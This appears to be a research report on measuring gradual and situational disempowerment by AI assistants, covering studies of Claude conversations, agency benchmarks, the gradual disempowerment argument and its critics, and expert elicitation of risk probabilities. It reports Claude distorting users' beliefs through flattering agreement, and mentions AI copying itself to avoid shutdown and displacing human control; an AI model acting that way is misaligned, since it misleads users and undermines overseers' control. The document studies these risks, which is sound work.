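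Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but warn against concluding that there were none. Some of the cases they found might have happened without a chatbot, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use one.

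The ratings are imprecise too. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that often confused "moderate" with "severe" could pass that check. This matters most for distorted actions, where moderate cases are about 53 times as common as severe ones. If the model wrongly rated 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would account for the entire severe rate. Mistakes in the other direction would hide severe cases. The researchers say that their method doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

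### Why user ratings don't help

Users can give a Claude conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. A developer that looked for distorted beliefs in conversations with low satisfaction scores would therefore tend to miss them.

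The users mostly took an active part, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude answered. Claude distorted beliefs most often by flattering users with agreement, and rarely by outright fabrication. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or simply that people like to defer.

Ratings matter for training because developers often use a "preference model", which predicts the responses that people would prefer, to decide what to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts chosen to elicit responses in which Claude takes over a user's judgement. Claude wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering responses much. Training with that preference model probably wouldn't make the problem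 much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models alone can't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

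The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and another 50 are complaints about stupid mistakes. If better models eliminate 40 of the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is the same. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A developer could separate the model's contribution from these changes by giving the same user messages to the old and new models and comparing the answers.

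### Tests of whether models support independence

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 models the same 3,000 simulated requests. They looked at six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- going along with the user's values instead of replacing them
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- declining to act as a partner or professional adviser

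Another AI model scored each answer out of ten. For example, when a student asked for guidance on a statistics problem but not the solution, an answer that included the solution lost seven points. Overall, the answers showed low to moderate support for human agency.

The benchmark's scores depend on contestable ideas about what agency is. To test respect for values, the researchers invented users with odd priorities, such as a fondness for palindromes, who had to choose between these and ordinary benefits such as money. A model scored well if it accepted the odd priority, but many people would want a chatbot to question a user who wants to turn down a better-paid job because the other company's name is a palindrome. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating their benchmark as an objective measure of agency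 or a score to maximise.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is broader, with 809 measures of psychological, physical and social effects. The team ran six simulated conversations per measure with each of ten leading models, 48,540 in total. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour.

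ImpactBench's 47% failure rate can be compatible with the rate of fewer than 1 in 1,000 in conversations with Claude. The benchmark counts many kinds of behaviour, and its simulated users put pressure on the model, whereas most real users want help with an essay or some code. It estimates how often a model fails once a difficult situation arises, and the developer needs its logs to find out how often such situations arise. If 1 in 10,000 of the example assistant's conversations resembled a test scenario and it failed in 47% of those, there would be about 2,350 failures a week.

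The AI judge is another source of error. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed. With only two possible verdicts, guessing can produce agreement about half the time, so the agreement beyond chance was only about two thirds of the maximum.

Neither benchmark involves a real user, so neither can detect a decline in anyone's abilities. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes following users over time and comparing them with a baseline, such as no AI support, to see whether repeated support leaves them more, less, or equally able to act independently.

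The developer of the example assistant could randomly give half of 2,000 new users a version that asks for their own view before it offers advice. After six months, it could ask all of them to compare two rental contracts without help, and check whether they notice the important clauses and can explain their choice. If users of the ordinary version did worse, that would be direct evidence about autonomy. But this experiment would only compare two versions of one product. Measuring the total effect of using a chatbot would require a group that used none for six months, and many people in that group would probably use one anyway.

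### Why institutions might stop serving people

Even a complete record of individual users would be of little help in measuring gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Everybody might hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values while their actions had less and less effect on the world.

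The argument that this could happen comes from Kulveit and colleagues, whose example of the falling labour share appeared earlier. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI will become able to do most of what institutions need people for.
3. Competition will push institutions to use AI instead, because those that don't will fall behind.
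4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses little when its citizens go on strike.
5. Losses in one area will weaken people's defences in the others.
6. Eventually people will have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The fifth step connects the economy, culture and the state. *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a conference version of the argument, states that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and that cultural changes affect the economy and politics. People who have lost their wages might normally vote for higher taxes on AI companies, but that is harder if AI also produces most of the news they read and advises the ministers they elect.

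No step in gradual disempowerment requires an AI system that disobeys its owner or wants power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The word "partly" in the first step matters a lot. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes and moral convictions matter too. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that there has never been a society in which nearly everyone was economically unnecessary. The closest precedents may be states that get their revenue from oil instead of taxing their citizens. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

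### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to the disempowerment argument on the grounds that people will still own capital when their labour is worthless. If AI systems don't earn wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. The owners would keep their power even if most people lost theirs. Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can still earn a living, but they couldn't if their labour were worthless.

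Davidson argues that people with money will decide what cultural content AI produces by choosing what to pay for. The reply is that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence demand as well as supply.

Davidson's main objection is that a few dozen politicians and executives would control the most powerful AI systems, and they would have little reason to let themselves lose power if those systems told them the truth and followed their instructions. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a small group in charge. He guesses that the disempowerment of *everyone*, despite well-aligned AI, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

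Defenders answer that AI systems may be loyal to an institution instead of to the people who run it. They compare this to Britain, which still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics of this comparison point out that kings didn't lose their power through gradual, unnoticed change. One was beheaded, and others gave up power because they knew what had happened to him.

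This dispute affects what an assessor should measure, even though most of the example assistant's users would lose their influence either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a conceptual scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and notes that such a scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everybody has lost half their influence, or that half the population has lost all of it. If Davidson is right, most of the danger would show up in the distribution.

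Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might run a ministry better. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests but places everyone under something like the legal guardianship that courts impose on adults who can't manage their own affairs. Krook argues that no material reward can make up for this loss of autonomy. Which view one accepts determines whether to measure how well decisions turn out or who makes them.

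Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would be so passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out opposition, conflict and collective action. People respond to what they expect AI to do, so a backlash could come long before the harm. This fits Davidson's view that a slow problem gives people time to respond. But strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers, and AI might remove that need. Opposition is therefore likely to work best early, when the evidence is weakest.

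### What a falling labour share would show

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators to monitor in the economy, culture and politics. Economic indicators include labour's share of income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI become. Political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do.

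Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to test because governments already publish it. Employee pay and benefits have recently made up about half of US gross domestic income, down from about 58% around 1970.

The figure of half isn't comparable with the figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, because measures near 60% usually also include part of what self-employed people earn. Most of the fall since 1970 happened before chatbots were in wide use. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things.

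The AI boom can lower labour's share of gross domestic income without replacing any workers. That income includes depreciation (the value equipment loses as it ages), and AI chips lose value quickly. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 50 is pay, 16 is depreciation and 34 is everything else. If new data centres earn just enough to cover an extra 2 of depreciation, total income rises to 102 and labour's share falls from 50% to about 49%. Total pay hasn't changed, and labour's share of income after depreciation is still 50 out of 84.

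More detailed data could help to separate these explanations:

| What to look at | Supports the hypothesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between industries | Labour's share falls most where AI does most of the work | It falls just as fast where companies hardly use AI |
| Labour's share after depreciation | It falls too | It stays level |
| The end of the data centre boom | The fall continues | Labour's share recovers |
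| Ordinary households' share of spending | It falls along with their pay | It holds up thanks to benefits, pensions and shares |

The last row is the most important, because the argument depends more on people's spending power than on their wages. With a labour share of 30%, ordinary households might still have a lot of influence if taxes and benefits maintained their spending power, at least for as long as the state kept paying. Labour's share could also overstate ordinary households' influence, because it includes the salaries of a few very well-paid executives.

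A labour share of about half should therefore change an assessor's mind only a little. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% probability that gradual disempowerment is under way, and thinks a labour share this low would have a 60% chance if it is under way and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to about 14%. A steady labour share would have been similarly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about what happens over decades.

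### Indicators for politics and culture

For politics, an assessor could start with the data behind the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, with records going back to 1789. A decline that appeared first in the countries or institutions that rely most on AI would be worth investigating.

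However, indexes of this kind can miss slow changes. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026) argue that it can be hard to identify when a democracy breaks down from indexes that combine many indicators into one score, because governments weaken institutions while preserving their outward form. Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to detect. Elections could be free, courts independent and newspapers uncensored while officials approved whatever the AI had drafted. The country might then score highly for democracy even though its voters no longer influenced government decisions.

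Cultural indicators have a similar problem when they count what AI produces rather than what people consume. If AI wrote 90% of new songs but people spent most of their time listening to the other 10%, a count of new songs would greatly exaggerate AI's influence. Time spent with AI-made content would be a better measure, although it still wouldn't show whether the content had changed anyone's mind.

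Nobody has said exactly what these indicators are meant to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that, even within military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. With that framework, researchers could look for it in data collected over many years. Until researchers specify in advance which readings would count against the hypothesis, its supporters can treat any bad news as confirmation, and its critics can attribute that news to other causes.

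### Attributing the harm to one model

Even if researchers established that people were losing influence, the developer of the example assistant would still have to work out how much its next release would add to that loss.

As with the twenty competing chatbots described earlier, comparing the world with and without each developer's release could show that no single release adds any harm, even as the total harm keeps growing.

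The problem remains even if each release has a measurable effect. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add at most 1 percentage point to the share of office decisions that nobody checks. If 20 companies each release a model in the same year, and each model adds 0.9 points, every safety case passes but the share rises by 18 points.

Bales argues that AI harms could make one another worse, which would make it even harder to divide the harm among the models that cause it. Suppose one model weakens trust in newspapers and another floods the internet with false stories. Each alone would do 1 unit of harm, but together they do 5, because people no longer have a trusted source to check the stories against. Adding up what each would do alone gives 2, which is too little. Removing either model would prevent 4 units, but blaming each for 4 gives a total of 8, which is too much. An assessor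 could split the 5 equally, but would then be deciding what is fair rather than measuring each model's harm.

Dividing the total harm among developers by market share would be simpler. If 500 million people used chatbots, the example assistant would be assigned 2% of the harm. This at least stops every developer from claiming that its share is zero, but it treats a chatbot that encourages people to think for themselves the same as one that doesn't. It also requires somebody to estimate the total, and no developer has access to its competitors' logs.

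*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from capable AI to lost jobs and then to lost autonomy. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. A developer can't do either by changing its model.

A safety case for the example assistant can still make narrower, checkable claims. The developer could show that the new version takes over users' decisions no more often than the old one when both receive the same requests, and publish how many accounts have repeated flagged conversations. The safety case should also say that these claims don't cover the combined effect of all the models on the market. Otherwise, a regulator with 20 successful safety cases on file might reasonably assume that somebody had assessed that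 effect.

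## Asking experts for probabilities

The experiments and logs leave gaps in what the developer of the example assistant knows. Nobody has measured how many votes a slanted voting guide would move in a real election, or how two years of daily advice affects a person's judgement. The usual way to fill such gaps is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists and combining them. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, and Murray and colleagues rely on it for most of the numbers in their six-step method.

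The structure matters because informal questioning gives unreliable answers. If the developer phones three professors it already knows and asks whether the assistant is risky, each will probably interpret the question differently. If it brings them together, whoever speaks first will influence the other two.

### The IDEA protocol

A widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) set out in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. It comes from ecology, where officials often have to make decisions about a species before anybody has good data on it. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, give the example of koala populations across Australia. With the preparation beforehand and the reporting afterwards, the procedure goes like this:

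1. Write a question that somebody could settle.
2. Recruit experts with different backgrounds.
3. Train them to express uncertainty in numbers.
4. Collect a private estimate from each expert, with a range.
5. Show everybody the estimates and discuss the reasons.
6. Collect a second private estimate.
7. Combine the second estimates with a formula.
8. Report the combined figure together with the spread.

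Two experts could agree on every fact and still give different answers to the question "How likely is the assistant to manipulate voters?" A better question describes an experiment: "In a randomised trial with 20,000 undecided voters, by how many percentage points would a guide with hidden instructions raise its candidate's vote share, compared with the same guide without them?" An ethics board would probably forbid this trial in a real election, but the question is still clear, and researchers could run a version with an imaginary election.

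For this question, the developer might recruit a persuasion researcher, a campaign manager, an election official and a journalist who has exposed influence operations. Averaging experts' estimates can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but not a mistake they all share, and people who trained in the same department tend to share mistakes.

Few of these experts state probabilities as part of their job, so Murray and colleagues give them forecasting advice and practice questions. They also bring in skilled forecasters to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

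Experts using IDEA give four numbers for each quantity, in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a figure and then adding a little on either side. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose the campaign manager's best guess is 10 points, with a range of 4 to 22 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 1 to 28 points.

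That conversion is crude, and it works worst for rare events. If an expert gives a probability of 1%, with a low of 0.2% and 50% confidence, the conversion produces a lower limit below zero.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and let people challenge one another's reasons, not to produce a consensus. Everybody then estimates again in private. This takes a lot of work because a risk model can contain dozens of quantities, each of which needs an estimate for about five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues found that one model could take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

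### Weighting experts by their answers

The simplest way to combine the final estimates is to count every expert equally. The statistician Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

The experts answer "seed" questions, either before the real questions or mixed in with them. The facilitator knows the answers to the seed questions, but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The outer two values form a 90% range. An expert gets a good calibration score if the truth falls inside these ranges about nine times in ten and is above the middle value about as often as below it. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because experts could otherwise protect themselves by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the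 two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets a weight of zero.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions, and only four of the ranges contain the true value. If the expert were well calibrated, a result this bad would happen about once in 7,000 tests. The expert is almost certainly overconfident, and Cooke's method would ignore their answers to the real questions, however eminent they are.

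The persuasion experiments could supply seed questions for experts who haven't read them, such as how far eight weeks of covert persuasion moved a vote on basic income, or how much of an AI's effect on opinions remained five to ten months later. An expert who claimed to be nearly certain of both answers but missed by a wide margin should probably have less influence on the estimate for the voting guide.

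Cooke's method has long been used in practice, including for civil aviation safety, earthquake resistance, public health and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The same paper cites a review that cross-validated the method on 33 professional studies, calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in most of these studies.

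Cross-validation was partly an answer to critics such as the decision analyst Robert Clemen, who objected in 2008 to comparisons that scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, which makes a method look better than it is. Ten questions also make a noisy test. A perfectly calibrated expert would still catch seven or fewer of the ten true values about 7% of the time, and could lose most of their influence through bad luck. The method can also give nearly all the weight to one or two people, which defeats the purpose of recruiting a varied panel.

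For slow harms, the bigger worry is that skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the harm being assessed. Scientists on Montserrat could often find out within months whether their forecasts had been right, and the next question was about the same volcano. An expert who correctly guessed the results of several persuasion experiments has shown some understanding of such experiments, which is relevant to the voting guide. That understanding is much less relevant to whether people will still influence their governments in 2060, and it's hard to think of seed questions that would test the right knowledge. The developer could ask how past technologies affected wages, but the answers would mostly reflect how much economic history each expert had read.

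### Combining 0.1%, 1% and 20%

Suppose the developer asks three experts for the probability that a slanted guide built on the assistant changes a regional election result within a year. After the discussion, they answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The developer could combine these estimates in at least three ways.

The mean is 21.1% divided by three, or 7.0%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%. For the geometric mean of odds, the developer converts each probability into odds (1/999, 1/99 and 1/4), multiplies them and takes the cube root. This gives odds of about 1/73, or a probability of 1.3%.

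The rules also respond very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.14% |

The mean makes sense if the experts have different theories of how voters behave and the developer can't tell which is right. If each theory has a one in three chance of being correct, the probability of the harm is the average of the three answers. The most worried expert's answer makes up 95% of the total. That much influence is appropriate if the expert may have seen something the others missed, but it makes the mean badly wrong if they misread the question.

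The median protects well against misreadings. In a large forecasting tournament described below, the median forecast was also considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But the median would be 1% even if the highest answer were 90%, so using it discards the information a safety assessor might most want.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who share the same evidence but interpret it with different errors, and who are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If new evidence, such as a leaked document, doubles each expert's odds, the combined odds also double. However, a single answer of exactly zero makes the combined figure zero, whatever the other experts answer. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts from the same tournament, found that between five and eight highly skilled forecasters had put the chance of a given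 kind of extinction at zero, and had to leave those answers out.

If the developer had set a limit of 2%, the mean would block the release while the other two rules would allow it. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers. It should also publish all three answers and the reasons behind them, because readers can't tell from "1.3%" that one of the three experts put the probability of harm at one in five. The reasons might reveal an assumption that no formula would, such as that no journalist would ever test the guide, and the other experts could then check it.

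### From a cybersecurity benchmark to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on one small part of AI risk. In their scenario, criminals have already tricked their way into a large company's computer systems. The experts estimated the probability that the criminals then succeed in creating and deploying malware with an AI model's help.

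The researchers described the model's capability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if it was the hardest their model could solve. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

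The experts' estimates came to 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. A developer could in principle convert a new model's score into a probability without convening the experts again.

Asking the experts for estimates twice proved useful straight away. On the easiest puzzle, six of the seven experts first wrote figures between 25% and 35%, while the seventh wrote 75%. After five minutes of discussion, the seventh changed this to 30%, which a survey with only one round would have missed.

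The discussion also seems to have increased disagreement among the experts, who met in two groups and received the same material. One group concluded that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other concluded that real malware development is messy in ways that puzzles aren't, so the same model would help very little. Members of each group moved towards their own group's reasoning, and the gap between the groups explains much of the width of the 40–65% range. A single group might have settled on one argument and produced a much narrower range without knowing anything more about malware.

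This was a small pilot study. Seven of the twenty invited experts finished, and the researchers excluded two because they had misunderstood the question. Participants had 15 minutes for each puzzle. The puzzles always came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt that this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few.

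### A matching question for manipulation or disempowerment

The developer of the example assistant could copy this design for covert political influence, replacing the puzzles with a persuasion experiment. It might ask experts, "If the model moves opinions by 10 percentage points in one conversation, and a campaign group builds an undetected voting guide on it, what is the probability that the guide changes the result of a regional election decided by less than one point?" The experts would answer for shifts of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 points, and the developer would then look up the estimate for its own model's result.

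This would be worth trying, but the same dispute would return and be harder to settle. Some experts would say that 10 points is an enormous effect, and others would say that paid volunteers chatting about an unfamiliar policy have little in common with voters in the last week of a campaign. In the cyber study, forecasters could at least estimate how often criminals succeed without AI, because they had real attacks to learn from, but nobody has a comparable record of elections that leaflets and fake accounts secretly swung.

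For gradual disempowerment, a matching question might be: "If AI can do 90% of office tasks as well as an experienced employee by 2030, what share of consumer spending will come from the poorer half of households in 2040?" Government statistics could provide the answer. However, experts who agreed on a figure could still disagree about whether it meant people had lost influence. The question also isn't about the assistant.

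Asking about disempowerment directly doesn't work well either. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in a group worried about AI and 2450 in a group of sceptics. The 405-year gap is hard to interpret because people might agree about everything that happens and still disagree about when the statement becomes true. The researchers also note that some participants wouldn't necessarily regard the outcome as bad.

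### How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

The best evidence on expert forecasts of AI risk comes from forecasts of extinction and similar disasters, which are at least easier to define than a loss of autonomy.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimate was about eight times as high.

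Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and could earn money by writing persuasive arguments. Some participants blamed the format, describing teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive.

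FRI tested that explanation in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, the one that produced the answers of 2045 and 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, wrote and argued on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

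The worried group and the sceptics still disagreed. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of civilisation. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything they had heard from the sceptics.

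The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

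A developer that convened a panel on gradual disempowerment should expect something similar. Another round of discussion will help if the experts have misunderstood the question or each other, but probably not much if they disagree about how history works.

### How wording changes the answers

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, and their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million.

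The first answer is 600,000 times as high as the second, whereas the experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed by a factor of eight. The graduates probably had neither number in mind before someone asked. More likely, many of them thought that extinction was "very unlikely but possible" and looked for a number that felt like that. A probability of 2% feels small among percentages but looks huge next to a list that includes lightning strikes.

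The follow-up changed both the format and the list of examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also tells us little about specialists, who may have thought about the number beforehand and are more used to probabilities. One FRI employee, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. But the effect could be much smaller and still be serious. If rewording a question lowered an expert's answer by a factor of only 1,000, it would turn 3% into 0.003%.

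AI researchers' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. The median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%. When the question asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Differences in who answered each version may explain part of the gap, but the pattern matches the conjunction fallacy, since the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

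The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

The developer can easily test for this by asking half of the panel for a percentage and the other half for the same probability as "1 in X". If the two halves' answers differ a hundredfold, the panel has no stable opinion about this harm. That result is worth reporting, even though it won't impress readers of the safety case.

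### Who answers, and how nobody can mark the answers

People who study a risk professionally usually chose to because they think it matters. In FRI's tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who remained were unusual even among those who signed up. For the 2023 project, the project's funder and the effective altruism community referred the worried participants. That was a sensible way to recruit for a study of disagreement, but it means the 20% figure does not represent the view of AI experts in general.

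Who sits on a panel can determine its answer. Suppose half of the world's specialists on chatbot dependence would say 5% and the other half 0.5%. A panel of ten would have a median of 5% if seven members came from the first half, and 0.5% if seven came from the second. Both panels would look respectable. The developer pays for the panel and wants to release its product, so it is better if someone else picks the members.

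The results also tend to look more precise than they are. One expert in the Cybench workshop put the criminals' chance of success at 25.1%, a tenth of a percentage point above the baseline. In the tournament, the median extinction forecasts had fairly narrow 95% confidence intervals, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones for most groups. But these intervals only measure how precisely FRI had estimated the median opinion. If a thousand people guess, the interval around their median guess will be tiny even if their guesses are far from the truth.

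Probability estimates for rare harms are harder to check than most forecasts. Meteorologists learn every day whether it rained, but if one expert puts the yearly chance of a harm at 1% and another at 0.1%, a year without the harm is consistent with both estimates. By the rule of three, ruling out the 1% estimate with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without the harm, or 300 similar products each watched for a year without it. If the harm develops slowly, observers may not even agree on whether it occurred that year.

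One possible way around this is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range ones. FRI checked the short-range forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

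The experts' forecasting record doesn't show that they are also right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and they were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Most importantly, FRI found almost no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so a developer can't use track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

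### The case for asking anyway

The more careful defenders of expert elicitation accept much of this criticism. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, argues that it can be a valuable addition to other evidence, but distinguishes topics on which someone has the knowledge to make informed predictions from topics on which no one does. An expert on persuasion, for example, has relevant knowledge about how a slanted guide would affect its readers. Probably no one is an expert in how societies respond when human labour loses its value, because that has never happened.

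Morgan also argues that elicitation should build on the best available research, not serve as a cheap substitute for it. The developer should turn to experts only when that research won't provide enough knowledge in time for a decision. By this standard, asking a panel how people react to a chatbot's advice is a waste of effort if the developer could find out from its own logs next month.

If the decision can't wait and the developer doesn't ask a panel of experts, a few managers will make the judgement in a meeting. They probably won't write down their probabilities, their reasons or who disagreed. Morgan also considers it inadequate to describe uncertainty only in words.

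The disagreements may matter less than they seem to. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project said they found their own low estimates alarming, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If every plausible estimate leads to the same decision, the developer doesn't need to know which is correct. This reasoning works for deciding whether to fund research into AI risk, but less well for deciding whether to release a chatbot, where estimates of 0.1% and 20% would probably lead to opposite decisions.

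Rosenberg and colleagues also found much more agreement when they asked about a longer period and a broader set of harms. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within a thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. The two groups disagreed more about how soon things would go wrong than about whether they would. This is some evidence that concern about slow harms isn't fringe, but it doesn't give the developer a probability of harm in the next year.

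### AI models as forecasters

Human experts are expensive and slow, so one alternative is to ask AI models. Murray and colleagues did this in their six-step method. They had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, including one who leads simulated attacks on companies, and averaged the answers. As expected, the estimates rose when the imagined attackers were more capable. Estimates based on two benchmarks that test similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

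This consistency is somewhat reassuring, but a panel can be consistently wrong. The simulated panel also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but that group may not have been the more accurate one. And because the same model played all five characters, they aren't equivalent to five separate experts. If the model has learned a mistaken idea about how people respond to persuasion, all five will probably share it.

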